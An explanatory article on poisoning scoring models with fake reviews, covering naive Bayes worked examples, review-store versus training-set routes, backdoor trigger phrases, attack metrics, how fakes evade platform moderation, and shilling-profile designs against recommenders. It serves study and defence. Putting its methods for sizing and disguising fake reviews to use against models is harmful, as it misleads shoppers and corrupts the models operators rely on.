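# Training-data poisoning with fake reviews: how it reaches scoring models and what it does to them

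## What a scoring model learns from reviews, and how fake ones change it

Data poisoning means changing what a machine-learning model learns by adding or altering examples in its training data. Online reviews are an obvious target because shops, booking sites and app stores collect them from strangers, and companies and researchers then train models on them. Anyone who posts a fake review may therefore be adding to a training set. The motive is usually commercial, with a seller wanting one product to score higher or a rival's to score lower.

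The targets are *scoring models*, meaning models that give a number or a rank to a text or an item. Three kinds matter here.

A *sentiment classifier* assigns a label to a text, most simply "positive" or "negative", often with a probability. In the standard method, described in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a developer collects labeled documents and an algorithm learns from them how to label new ones. Labeling reviews takes almost no extra work, because the reviewer's own star rating can serve as the label.

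A *star-rating predictor* estimates how many stars a user would give an item they have not rated. *Joint Deep Modeling of Users and Items Using Reviews for Recommendation* (Zheng, Noroozi and Yu, 2017) introduced a well-known one, DeepCoNN, that works from review text. DeepCoNN merges every review the user has written into one document and every review of the item into another, runs each document through its own neural network, and combines the two outputs into a predicted rating.

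A *recommender system* uses records of which items each user rated, clicked or bought to produce a ranked list of items for that user. One standard method, matrix factorisation, needs only the table of ratings. It assigns each user and each item a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a user's list with an item's list approximates the known ratings. It then combines the lists in the same way to predict the missing ratings. An attacker can influence the table by creating *fake profiles*, which are fabricated accounts together with the ratings and reviews they post. Researchers who study recommender systems call this a *shilling attack*. The *target item* is the product or business whose score or rank the attacker wants to change.

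Predictors and recommenders overlap, because a shop can rank items by predicted stars. Many papers call a model a "review-based recommender system" when it only predicts star ratings.

### Thirty fake reviews and one brand name

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, learns by counting, which makes it possible to follow a poisoning attack with a pocket calculator. In the version used here the classifier notes only which words are present in a review. For each word it compares two shares, the share of positive training reviews that contain the word and the share of negative ones that do, and the logarithm of their ratio is the word's weight:

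weight = ln (share of positive reviews with the word ÷ share of negative reviews with the word)

To label a new review, the classifier adds the weights of the review's words to a starting value that reflects how many positive and negative reviews the training set holds. If the sum is above zero, it labels the review positive. Ignoring repetition does little harm because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, whether a word occurs seems to matter more for sentiment than how often.

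Suppose the training set holds 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and a kettle maker's brand name appears in 10 of each. The name's weight is ln((10/1000) ÷ (10/1000)) = ln 1 = 0, so it doesn't affect a review's score. This is correct for a brand that people like and dislike equally often.

Now someone adds 30 fake positive reviews that mention the brand. There are 1,030 positive reviews, 40 of them with the name, and the weight becomes

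ln ((40/1030) ÷ (10/1000)) = ln 3.88 ≈ 1.36.

A mention of the brand now multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 3.9. Before the attack, the classifier gave a mildly disappointed review whose other words add up to −1 a 27% probability of being "positive". Afterwards the sum is about +0.39 (the name contributes 1.36, and the larger number of positive reviews another 0.03), which raises the probability to 60%, so the classifier labels the complaint positive. A furious review whose other words add up to −3 goes from 5% to 17% and stays negative, so the attack flips mild complaints but not the harshest ones.

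The operator of the classifier would probably not notice the change. Suppose that before the poisoning it labelled 85% of reviews correctly on a fresh test set of 2,000, with the same make-up as the original training data. Only 20 of those reviews mention the kettle brand. Ten are positive, and the new weight pushes their scores in the right direction. The other ten are negative. If the classifier labelled all ten correctly before and now labels them all positive, the number of correct labels falls from 1,700 to 1,690 and accuracy falls from 85% to 84.5%. Drawing a different random sample of 2,000 reviews would typically change the accuracy by more than that (one standard error is 0.8 of a percentage point).

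*Clean accuracy*, the accuracy on ordinary inputs that the attack does not target, changes even less. If the fakes use all other words at the same rate as genuine positive reviews, no other weight changes. Reviews without the brand name then gain only the 0.03 from the starting value, enough to change the classification of a few that were already near the boundary. *The Bernoulli model*, a page from a 2008 textbook, describes a fuller version of the classifier that also counts the words a review lacks. In that version, the absence of the brand name becomes very slight evidence of a negative review, since 990 of 1,030 positive reviews lack it, against 990 of 1,000 negative ones. This evidence exactly cancels the shift in the starting value, so reviews that do not mention the brand keep the scores they had before.

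The arithmetic also shows what the attacker's 30 reviews have to outweigh. They make up about 1.5% of the enlarged training set, but this percentage is close to irrelevant. If the training set were ten times larger and the brand still appeared in only 10 reviews of each kind, the same 30 fakes would give a weight of 1.38. If the original set instead contained the name in 200 reviews of each kind, they would give 0.11. Genuine mentions of the brand dilute the poison and other reviews do not, so an obscure brand is far cheaper to promote than a famous one. (Practical versions of naive Bayes add one to every count, so that a word missing from one class does not produce a probability of zero. With that correction the weight in the main example is 1.29 instead of 1.36.)

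Neural classifiers do not count words in this way, and how far the pattern carries over to them is a question for experiments.

### Two ways in: the training set and the review store

In the kettle example, the fake reviews don't affect the classifier until the operator next trains it, which changes its weights. Fake reviews can also reach some models through a *review store*, a collection of reviews that the model reads each time it makes a prediction. A fake review in the store changes the model's input but not its weights.

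Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation*, set out the difference in one line of notation. Their general star-rating predictor computes

predicted rating = f (E_u, E_i, S_u, S_i).

E_u and E_i are ID embeddings, lists of numbers set during training for the user and the item. S_u and S_i are the stored reviews by the user and of the item. Adding a fake review to S_i can change the prediction at once, but the embeddings don't change until someone retrains the model, which is why Chiang and colleagues did not attack predictors that rely on embeddings alone. DeepCoNN instead uses stored text and has no embeddings for individual users or items. Its networks slide filters across the merged reviews and keep only each filter's strongest response. If a new review triggers a stronger response, that response replaces the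 old value, however many honest reviews there are.

Deleting a fake review from the store undoes its effect immediately, but deleting it from the training data, or removing the account that posted it, doesn't change the model until the operator retrains it. A fake review in the store affects only the predictions that use it, normally those for one item, whereas a changed word weight affects the score of every text containing that word, including reviews on other websites if the operator uses the classifier there.

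Papers often don't separate attacks on a model's training from attacks on a finished model. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) defines poisoning as injecting malicious data into a recommender's training set, but its examples include the attack by Chiang and colleagues, which uses a finished model and never retrains it. *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) also uses "poisoning" for fake profiles that contain both numerical ratings and written reviews. Such a profile could work by either route or both. The ratings have no effect until the model is retrained, while the text takes effect immediately if the model reads reviews from a store. A fake review that works through the store might not have changed the model in training, where it would be only one part of the data.

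### Aims and labels

The kettle attack is *targeted*: it changes the scores of one brand and tries to leave everything else as it was. An *indiscriminate* attack tries to make the model worse for everyone. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this "availability poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because a model that is wrong often enough is no longer available for use. Recommender researchers call it "system degradation". *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes it mainly to competitors of the platform, and targeted manipulation to individual vendors. Some published attacks pursue both aims at once, with a setting that controls the balance between them.

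The aims pose very different problems for the defender. NIST observes that indiscriminate poisoning is usually detectable because it causes a large drop in the accuracy figures that operators already monitor. The half-point loss in the kettle example would be too small to detect this way.

NIST puts attacks that teach a model to respond to a particular pattern in a separate class, backdoor poisoning. In a text model the pattern is a *trigger phrase*, a word or name that makes the poisoned model give the score the attacker wants. According to NIST, only backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs the model later sees, because somebody has to put the trigger into those inputs. If the trigger is a brand name, genuine customers type it into their reviews themselves, so the attacker only has to poison the training data.

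Poisoned examples also differ in whether their labels are correct. *Correct-label* poison has labels that fit the text, such as a glowing review with five stars. *False-label* poison has labels that contradict it, such as a scathing review with five stars. NIST makes a related distinction based on whether the attacker controls the labels. With malware, for example, an antivirus company assigns the label, not the attacker. On a review site, the same person normally supplies both the text and the stars, so an attacker can choose either kind of poison.

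The thirty fakes above had correct labels. If they had been complaints labelled positive, the brand name would have received the same weight, 1.36, because the classifier counts the name and ignores the words around it. But the weights of those other words would have changed too. Suppose "awful" appears in 5 genuine positive reviews and 100 negative ones, for a weight of −3.0. If all thirty falsely labelled fakes contain it, the weight shrinks to −1.1, and the classifier becomes worse at recognising complaints about anything. False labels therefore reduce accuracy on genuine reviews, and a simple check of each review's text against its star rating has a good chance of catching them. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to prefer correct labels, even if that means posting more reviews. NIST reports that backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples to work when the attacker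 doesn't control the labels.

### What the attacker knows

Published attacks differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows, and their results are hard to compare without that information. NIST distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A *white-box* attacker knows the model fully, including its architecture, settings and training data. Sellers aren't expected to know this much, but researchers assume it to find the worst case. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the learned weights, or the model but not the data. A *black-box* attacker has at most the outputs that the model shows to users.

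The attacker's knowledge of the model matters because choosing effective fake data is a nested problem, which Wang, Gao and colleagues state formally. The attacker searches for the fake data that will produce the most favourable result once the operator has trained a model on genuine and fake data together. Testing a set of fakes properly would mean retraining the operator's model, which an outsider cannot do. Many attackers in the literature therefore train a *surrogate model*, a stand-in built from public data or from the real model's visible outputs. They tune the fakes against it and hope that the real model reacts similarly, but each experiment has to show whether it does.

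"Black-box" attackers vary widely in how much they can learn about a system. Chiang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who cannot see inside the predictor but can repeatedly get its predicted ratings with a candidate review in place, while training a program to write more effective reviews. Real shops do not provide such predictions on request. Someone who sees only a public page of recommendations is also a black-box attacker, but has much less information. An attacker's knowledge is separate from their *write access*, which is what they can add to or change in the data.

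### How researchers measure the effect

Studies of attacks on recommenders and star-rating predictors often use three measures, which can give conflicting results for the same attack. One is *prediction shift*, the average amount by which the attack changes the target item's predicted rating. Chiang and colleagues average it over users who have not rated the item, then over all attacked items. Another is *hit ratio*, written HR@10 for a list of ten. HR@10 is the share of genuine users, among those who have not yet rated the target item, whose top ten recommendations include it.

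*NDCG@10* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is higher the nearer the item ranks to the top of the list. With a single target item, the formula in the survey of attacks and defences by Wang and colleagues reduces to 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1) for each user, or zero if the item is outside the top ten. Rank 1 gives 1.0, rank 3 gives 0.5 and rank 10 gives 0.29. NDCG@10 is the average of these values over users.

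Here are five invented users, none of whom has rated the target item.

| User | Predicted stars, before → after | Rank of target item, before → after | NDCG@10 credit, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 → 4.4 | 3 → 1 | 0.50 → 1.00 |
| B | 3.9 → 4.1 | 14 → 10 | 0 → 0.29 |
| C | 3.5 → 3.7 | 40 → 22 | 0 → 0 |
| D | 3.1 → 3.3 | 85 → 60 | 0 → 0 |
| E | 2.8 → 3.0 | 130 → 105 | 0 → 0 |

The prediction shift is 0.2 stars for every user. HR@10 doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 because the item enters user B's top 10. NDCG@10 rises from 0.10 to 0.26, and most of that gain comes from user A, whose top 10 already contained the item. The item stays out of the top 10 for users C, D and E. The same 0.2-star shift can change a user's list a lot or not at all, depending on how close the scores of competing items are near the top, so prediction shift alone does not establish that more people saw the product.

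The hit ratio also depends on which users are counted. Wang and colleagues divide by all users, including those who have already rated the item. If 200 of 1,000 users have already rated it and 40 of the remaining 800 get it in their top ten, the hit ratio is 4% by this formula but 5% among users who could still discover the item. The level before the attack matters too, because even lists of ten drawn at random from a catalogue of 1,000 items would include the target for 1% of users.

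Researchers check whether an attack has made a rating model less accurate overall by comparing its predicted ratings with actual ones. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars give an MAE of 1.0 and an RMSE of 1.22.

Detection systems have two measures of their own. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and *recall* is the share of fake accounts that the system flags. If a site has 50 fake accounts and a detector flags 60 accounts, 40 of them fake, its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. The F1 score combines the two and falls sharply if either is low. In this example it is 0.73.

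*Attack size* is the number of fake profiles, usually given as a percentage of genuine users. Fifty fake profiles on a site with 1,000 genuine users make an attack size of 5%. If each fake profile contains 30 ratings and the genuine users have posted 100,000, the same attack adds only 1.5% to the ratings. Both percentages are correct, so a lower percentage in one paper does not necessarily mean that its attack needs fewer fake profiles.

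## How fake reviews get from a website into a training set

Researchers usually report attack size by counting the fake profiles already in the training data. On a real website, some fakes never reach the training data. If only one in ten does, an attacker has to post about 300 reviews to get the thirty kettle reviews from the earlier example into the training set.

### From posting to deployment

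To post a fake five-star review of the kettle, the author needs an account that the site allows to review that product. In 2025 Google restricted posting for more than 782,000 accounts that had broken its rules, according to its *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*. Yelp, the American site for reviews of local businesses, sometimes switches off posting on the page of a business that has gone viral. These measures work against known offenders and sudden crowds of reviewers, so they would not stop a new account from posting a single fake review of a kettle.

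Sites then moderate the reviews, and they stop most of the fakes they catch at this step. Amazon analyses each review automatically before publication, and the vast majority go online right away. If the company is confident that a review is fake, it blocks it. If the review is only suspicious, human investigators look for more evidence. Yelp's software uses hundreds of signals to sort reviews into "recommended" and "not recommended", while its staff remove others outright. A later section explains how detection works.

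If the review gets through, it becomes a row in the site's database, with a user, a product, a star rating and a text. A model with a review store can read it at once, and so can an AI assistant that searches the web before it answers. Assistants already draw on review sites often. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) describes an analysis of 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands, which the firm Seer Interactive carried out for the review site Trustpilot. The answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site.

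A fake review must stay on the site until someone collects it for training, and the site can remove it before then. For example, when Yelp closes an account for deceptive behaviour, it deletes all of that account's reviews. But a fake that nobody checks again can stay up for years. People had submitted 398 million reviews to Trustpilot by the end of 2025, so the archive is several times larger than that year's intake of about 70 million.

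Then an engineer takes a snapshot, a copy of the reviews as they stand on a particular day. The date matters because moderators remove some reviews after they appear. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, reports on a study of 2.7 million Google Maps reviews. At the rate in the title, a copy of 100,000 reviews made on the day they appeared would include about 1,950 that were gone a week later. Not all of those were fake, and some fakes surely last longer than a week. Still, leaving out the newest reviews gives moderators time to remove fakes before they are copied. Later deletions on the site don't change the copy.

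A platform's own engineers can copy the internal database and drop every review that the fraud team has flagged. Outsiders usually have only the public pages, which they collect with automated tools that shops try to block. In *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026), TechSpot reported that Amazon's safeguards against unauthorised copying can also shut out genuine customers. Such safeguards make it harder to build a dataset but don't keep fake reviews out of it.

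Labelling offers little protection against fake reviews. If the star rating serves as the label, a fake five-star review is marked "positive" without anyone reading it. Labelling the texts by hand would hardly help, because a sentiment label doesn't cover whether the reviewer bought or used the product. An annotator would correctly mark "best kettle I've ever owned" as positive even if the reviewer had never owned the kettle. A check for duplicate texts at this stage would catch copied fakes, but not those reworded by their author or a language model.

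A large operator may retrain on only a random sample of its reviews, but on average this doesn't change the proportion of fakes. A one-in-ten sample of the kettle data would contain about 103 positive reviews, three of them fake, and 100 negative ones, with about one genuine mention of the brand in each class. With those counts, the brand name's weight is still 1.36. Individual samples vary, and there is about a 4% chance that one contains none of the thirty fakes.

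Before deployment, the operator tests the new model, commonly on a randomly held-out portion of the same snapshot. That portion contains fakes in about the same proportion and with the same labels. A model that has learned to call every mention of the kettle brand positive gets those fakes right, which partly hides its mistakes on genuine complaints. Comparing the old and new models brand by brand would reveal the jump in the kettle brand's scores. A test set from a source the attacker couldn't write to would also reveal it, but would cost extra money.

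### Who can write what

How far a fake gets along this path depends on write access, which ranges from a single account to control over the whole dataset.

With one ordinary account, a person can post one review per product, or a handful across several. In 2010, for example, the British historian Orlando Figes posted reviews on Amazon that praised his own books and criticised those of his rivals. Tripadvisor (2025) classed 54% of the fraudulent reviews it counted on its travel site for 2024, nearly 1.5 million, as "review boosting", in which owners, employees or other people connected with a business praise it. One such review would not affect a model much, but going by the kettle arithmetic, ten or twenty for an obscure guesthouse might.

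Getting dozens or hundreds of reviews normally means paying for them, and the market is well organised. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes this market. Sellers and business owners look for reviewers on other platforms, especially Facebook, and offer free products or commissions in return for five stars. Specialised websites do the same on a larger scale, directing the work of individuals or bots. The practice is usually called review brokerage. Brokers operate more or less openly, and they have become better at evading detection as platforms have improved it.

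Language models have made fake reviews cheaper to write. In September 2026 Singapore's competition regulator alleged that one provider had supplied about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews and paid reviewers recruited on Telegram, a messaging app. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), clients also got a dashboard for managing their ratings. A training set for a local recommender built from the same city's reviews would contain fakes for about 100 target items, all from one supplier.

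Platforms place more trust in established accounts and in reviewers who have bought the product, so brokers supply those too. Which? (2022), the British consumer organisation, contacted agents who recruit reviewers for Amazon sellers. The reviewer buys an item with their own money and gets the money back only after posting a five-star review. Amazon records a real customer, payment and delivery, so an engineer who keeps only verified purchases in the training set removes the cheapest fakes but keeps these. The seller's main cost is the product itself, so such a review costs far less for a phone cable than for a washing machine.

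Operators of fake accounts can also give them a false history. According to a US indictment reported by The Columbian, operators "aged" fake Amazon accounts with fictitious purchases over a long period, so that the reviews seemed to come from genuine buyers. A filter that flags new accounts would miss them.

Sellers have another kind of access because they help determine which product a review belongs to. The clearest documented case is The Bountiful Company, a vitamin and supplement maker that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against in February 2023. Amazon lets vendors link products that differ only in narrow ways, such as colour or size. Linked products share a page, which shows their combined number of ratings, average stars and reviews. According to the FTC, Bountiful asked Amazon during 2020 and 2021 to link new supplements to established ones with different formulas.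 In March 2020, for example, it had two new stress remedies linked to three older products. In an internal email, the company conceded that customers did not much like the new remedies, but sales "spiked the second we variated the pages".

Bountiful agreed to pay $600,000, and the FTC later finalized the order. The case was the agency's first against what it calls review hijacking.

A product can also gain misleading reviews when it joins a page that already has genuine reviews of a different product. With invented numbers, if a new supplement has 10 ratings that average 3.0 stars and joins a page with 990 ratings that average 4.6, the page shows 4.58. This would barely affect a sentiment classifier, since each text still matches its stars. But a recommender or a star-rating predictor could learn something badly wrong about the new product if its training data identify items by page. Checks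 on accounts and writing style won't catch the problem, because both are genuine. The operator would have to compare what the reviews describe with what is on sale.

Insiders at the platform can go further. A federal indictment in Seattle charged six people with paying more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees*, 2020). According to the indictment, the workers reinstated seller accounts that Amazon had suspended, some of them for manipulating reviews, and passed on details of Amazon's internal algorithms, which helped the consultants flood competitors' listings with invented negative reviews. By February 2023, four of the six had pleaded guilty, one of them had been sentenced to 20 months in prison, and a fifth was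 awaiting trial (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*, 2023).

According to the US Attorney, the bribes also bought the removal of bad reviews. People with lower levels of access can only add or move data, whereas an insider can delete genuine reviews, which has a large effect when there are few of them. Suppose someone removes five of the ten negative reviews that mention the kettle brand and adds nothing. The brand's weight rises from 0 to ln ((10/1000) ÷ (5/995)) ≈ 0.69, about the same as if ten fake positive reviews had been added. A later search for fakes would find nothing, because none were posted.

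An attacker who supplies or compiles the dataset has the most power. They don't need accounts or have to get past moderation, and they can include reviews that never appeared on a website. They can also easily add false labels. A commercial faker has little reason to post a scathing review with five stars, because it would confuse shoppers, but a dishonest compiler can insert thousands of them, and only someone who opens the file will see them. None of the commercial cases above involved this level of access. Researchers who edit the training file directly in an experiment do have it, so their results don't apply to someone who can only pay a few dozen people to post reviews.

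### How much the platforms catch

The large platforms publish yearly counts of the reviews they stop. Trustpilot's total rose from 4.5 million in 2024 to 7.8 million in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). Business Quarter reports that automated systems made 91% of the removals and that the company has more than 200 specialists for difficult cases. For Tripadvisor, NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024* gives the number of submissions. The counts are hard to compare because the companies count different things.

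| Platform and year | Reviews stopped | Total for comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 7.8 million fakes removed | about 70 million submitted (11%) | NewsIreland.EU |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 2.7 million fraudulent | 31.1 million submitted (about 8%) | Tripadvisor, NBC DFW |
| Yelp, 2025 | 11% removed by staff, 17% not recommended | about 22 million submitted | Yelp |
| Google Maps, 2025 | over 292 million blocked or removed for breaking any policy | more than 1 billion published | Google |
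| Amazon, 2025 | "hundreds of millions" of suspected fakes blocked | not given | Amazon |

Yelp's 11% includes every review removed because Yelp closed its author's account for breaking the rules. Most of the rise in closures came from airline phone-support scams, which have little to do with star ratings. Yelp's automated systems also filtered out nearly half a million suspected AI-written reviews, roughly 2% of submissions. That count can include honest reviews, because Yelp forbids AI-written text even when a customer has used a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph.

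Amazon's figure is the least informative. The company said it blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022 and more than 275 million in 2024, so "hundreds of millions" for 2025 could be an increase or a decrease. Without the number of reviews submitted, outsiders can't convert any of these figures into a rate.

Companies and governments also act against the trade in fake reviews. In 2025, Amazon's lawsuits and other legal steps shut down more than 100 websites that tried to facilitate fake reviews or scams. Yelp identified over 1,100 groups, posts or individuals that were apparently buying or selling reviews, and sent more than 1,020 reports to other platforms, which removed the content in response to about 60% of them.

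A US rule against fake reviews, with civil penalties, has been in force since October 2024. Trustpilot's chief executive welcomed it in a Fortune commentary, *Here's why we support the FTC's crackdown on fake consumer reviews* (Blair, 2024). Since April 2025, British law has required any business that publishes consumer reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and has said it will appeal.

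### Why removals do not measure what remains

It is tempting to read "11% removed" as a sign of how dirty the remaining reviews are, or else of how clean. It is neither. What matters for a training set is the number of fakes that got through, and that depends on the detector's recall, the share of all fakes that it catches:

fakes remaining = fakes removed × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

Even on the generous assumption that all 7.8 million reviews Trustpilot removed were fake, the number of fakes left depends on recall, the share of all fakes that were caught. If recall was 95%, about 410,000 fakes remained among the 62 million or so reviews still standing, or one in 150. If it was 50%, 7.8 million remained, or one in eight. The published removal count is the same in both cases, but a model trained on the remaining reviews would be exposed to 19 times as many fakes in the second.

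Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Trustpilot removed 73% more fakes in 2025 than in 2024, which could mean more fraud, better detection or a broader definition of "fake". Tripadvisor found more than twice as many in 2024 as in 2022. A company vice president attributed this at least partly to a stricter policy and better detection. If that is right, the site may have become cleaner even though it found more fakes.

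Estimating a detector's recall requires knowing which reviews are fake without relying on the detector. One way is to plant some. In an undercover investigation, Which? bought reviews and tracked what happened to them on Google and Trustpilot. Some passed moderation. The investigators also found a French review that translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews", posted twice within two days by different reviewers. One of their hired reviewers had also given five stars to a business with a Trustpilot score of 4.9 from 974 reviews, and 91% of that business's five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed anything else. That share is striking, but it doesn't prove fraud, because newcomers are common on Trustpilot. More than 23 million people posted their first review there in 2025. Trustpilot later said it had removed suspected fakes from the businesses involved.

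A test like this shows that fake reviews get through, but it can't be used to estimate recall for the whole site because a few purchases from a few brokers aren't a random sample of the fake-review trade.

The platforms have better data, such as payment details and account histories, and don't have to share them. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews, including whether the company has a business interest in leaving fakes up, but has made no finding. Canadian Grocer's *Competition Bureau loses bid for Amazon data in fake reviews case* (2026) reports that the Bureau went to court for internal data it hoped would help prove that Amazon hosts fake reviews, and lost. A researcher who wants to know how much of a dataset is fake therefore has little chance of getting such data.

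### Fakes in public datasets

Many experiments in this field, and many working models, use public collections of reviews. Two of the best known are Amazon Reviews, which academics compiled from Amazon's product pages, and the Yelp Open Dataset, which Yelp releases itself. Fake reviews posted on either site can end up in these collections.

A dataset copied from a shop's public pages leaves out reviews that the shop blocked or removed before the pages were copied. It can still contain fakes that the shop missed, and its compilers are poorly placed to find them. Amazon's checks, for example, draw on the behaviour of buyers and sellers, and a product page shows very little of that. If Amazon later exposes a ring of paid reviewers and deletes everything they wrote, those reviews stay in every copy that researchers downloaded earlier.

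Anyone using Yelp data should first check whether the file includes reviews that Yelp's software did not recommend. In 2025, 70% of submitted reviews were recommended and 17% were not, so almost 20% of a file containing both would be reviews that Yelp's own system had set aside. Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Yelp’s Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, found that Yelp disproportionately classifies reviews by less established users as not recommended. Some of those users are honest newcomers, so a model trained only on recommended reviews sees fewer of their reviews. Fake reviews from an account that someone has patiently aged are more likely to stay in the file.

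It is harder to establish what platforms do internally with the reviews they remove. In the announcements of their 2025 reports, Amazon and Yelp describe how they keep fakes away from shoppers, but neither company mentions whether it also removes those reviews from the data used to train its recommender or ranking models. Removing a review from the site and removing it from training data are separate operations, and in a large company separate teams may well handle them. A platform also has good reason to keep removed reviews, since it can use them to train a fraud detector. They do no harm in the detector's training set, where they are labeled "fake", but they poison a recommender's training set if they enter it with their five-star ratings as the labels.

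### Written for shoppers

Most commercial fakes are written to sway shoppers, so any effect they have on a model may be a by-product. The evidence on motive supports this fairly consistently. Bountiful's staff wrote about visibility, and about borrowing the "best seller" and "Amazon's Choice" badges of older products. Brokers promise five-star ratings, which customers see. Nothing in Osborne's account of the market, or in the messages that agents sent to Which?, suggests that buyers of fake reviews care what a sentiment classifier learns from them.

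The bribery case is a partial exception, because the fakers did have an algorithm in mind. The Columbian reported that the consultants paid for information on the algorithm Amazon uses to rank reviews, and that their clients could then order reviews designed to lift them above competitors in search results. But they wanted a good position in the existing system, and they didn't need to change what a model learns to get it.

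The experiments probably overstate the damage done by each review bought from a broker. The simulated attacker typically chooses fakes for their effect on a model, often with the help of a surrogate model, while a broker's reviewers try to sound like satisfied customers. But the thirty fakes in the kettle example weren't optimised either. They were ordinary praise with correct labels and a brand name in the text, which is what a seller orders. And a broker's typical customer, a little-known vendor with a new product, has few genuine reviews to dilute the fakes.

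The by-products may also partly cancel out. Osborne notes that honest sellers, with no other remedy, are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves. If every kettle maker bought thirty, a classifier would score kettles in general too highly, but a recommender might rank them in much the same order as before, with any companies that refused to buy reviews dropping down the list.

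## Fake rating profiles against recommender systems

Most published attacks on recommender systems use only star ratings. A later section covers fake profiles that also contain written reviews. Ratings alone can do damage because a new account adds a row to the table the recommender learns from, and that row can change the recommendations shown to people who have never come across the account.

### How a new account changes other people's lists

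The effect is easiest to follow in *user-based* filtering, one of the oldest methods. To predict how Alice will rate a book, the system finds the users whose past ratings are most like hers, her neighbours, and averages the ratings they gave the book. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, give an example with ratings from 0 to 1, in which an author called Eve promotes her own book, Item 6. These are the rows that matter:

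| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | ? | |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| User 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| User 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.97 |

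Before the attack, Alice's closest neighbour is User 3, who rated Eve's book 0.0, so the system predicts 0.0 for Alice. Fake 1 has the same ratings as Alice, so it becomes her closest neighbour and the prediction rises to 1.0. Using more neighbours doesn't help much. The average over the three closest, weighted by similarity, rises from 0.11 to 0.67 because two of the three are now fake.

*Item-based* filtering compares columns instead of rows. It finds items with rating patterns similar to that of Eve's book, then averages Alice's ratings of those items. Burke and colleagues point out that this is harder to attack. Eve controls every entry in a fake row, but she can only add to her book's column, which also holds all the genuine ratings. The fakes in the example would backfire against an item-based system because they make the book's column less like the others. Fakes designed around Alice's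 favourite items work much better, raising the similarity between Eve's book and Item 1 from −0.78 to 0.77, but Eve would have to know what Alice likes.

Matrix factorisation gives every user and item a short list of numbers, and fake ratings change the target item's list. In a simplified model, each list has only one number, and the model multiplies the user's number by the item's to predict how far the rating will be from the average. If five genuine users, each with the number 1, have rated a kettle one star below average, the best-fitting number for the kettle is −1. If five fake users who also have the number 1 then rate it two stars above average, the best fit becomes (5 × (−1) + 5 × 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5, and the predicted rating rises by 1.5 stars for every genuine user with the number 1. If the fake users had the number 0, their ratings would have no effect, because the model would predict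 an average rating for them whatever the kettle's number. A fake user's number depends largely on what else the account has rated, which is why attackers also rate items other than the target.

### The parts of a fake profile

A fake profile gives the target item the highest possible rating, or the lowest if the attacker wants to harm it. It also rates other items so that the account resembles a genuine user's. Researchers call most of these *filler items*. Those the attacker picks for a particular reason, such as bestsellers that many people have rated, are *selected items*, although several papers use "filler" for both. The profile leaves the rest of the catalogue unrated.

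In a *random attack*, the filler ratings scatter around the average of all ratings on the site. In an *average attack*, they scatter around each filler item's own average, so the fake user roughly agrees with general opinion on those items and becomes a closer neighbour to ordinary users. A *bandwagon attack* adds top ratings for a few very popular items. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues use *The Da Vinci Code* as their example in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*. So many people have rated it that a fake profile containing it has something in common with almost any user.

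Mobasher and colleagues also propose a *segmented attack*, aimed at one group of customers. A children's fantasy writer would rather reach Harry Potter fans than gardeners, so would link their book to titles those fans already like. The attack exploits a weakness of item-based systems by making the target item's ratings column resemble those of the group's favourites.

### The 2004 MovieLens experiment

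Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, compared random and average attacks using 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. Their 22 target films ranged from one with no ratings to one with 2,654. They ran 24 experiments, covering every combination of attack type, number of fake profiles (25, 50 or 100), goal (promotion or demotion) and recommender (user-based or item-based). The simulated attacker knew summary statistics, such as the overall mean of 3.6 stars or the average for each film, but no individual user's ratings.

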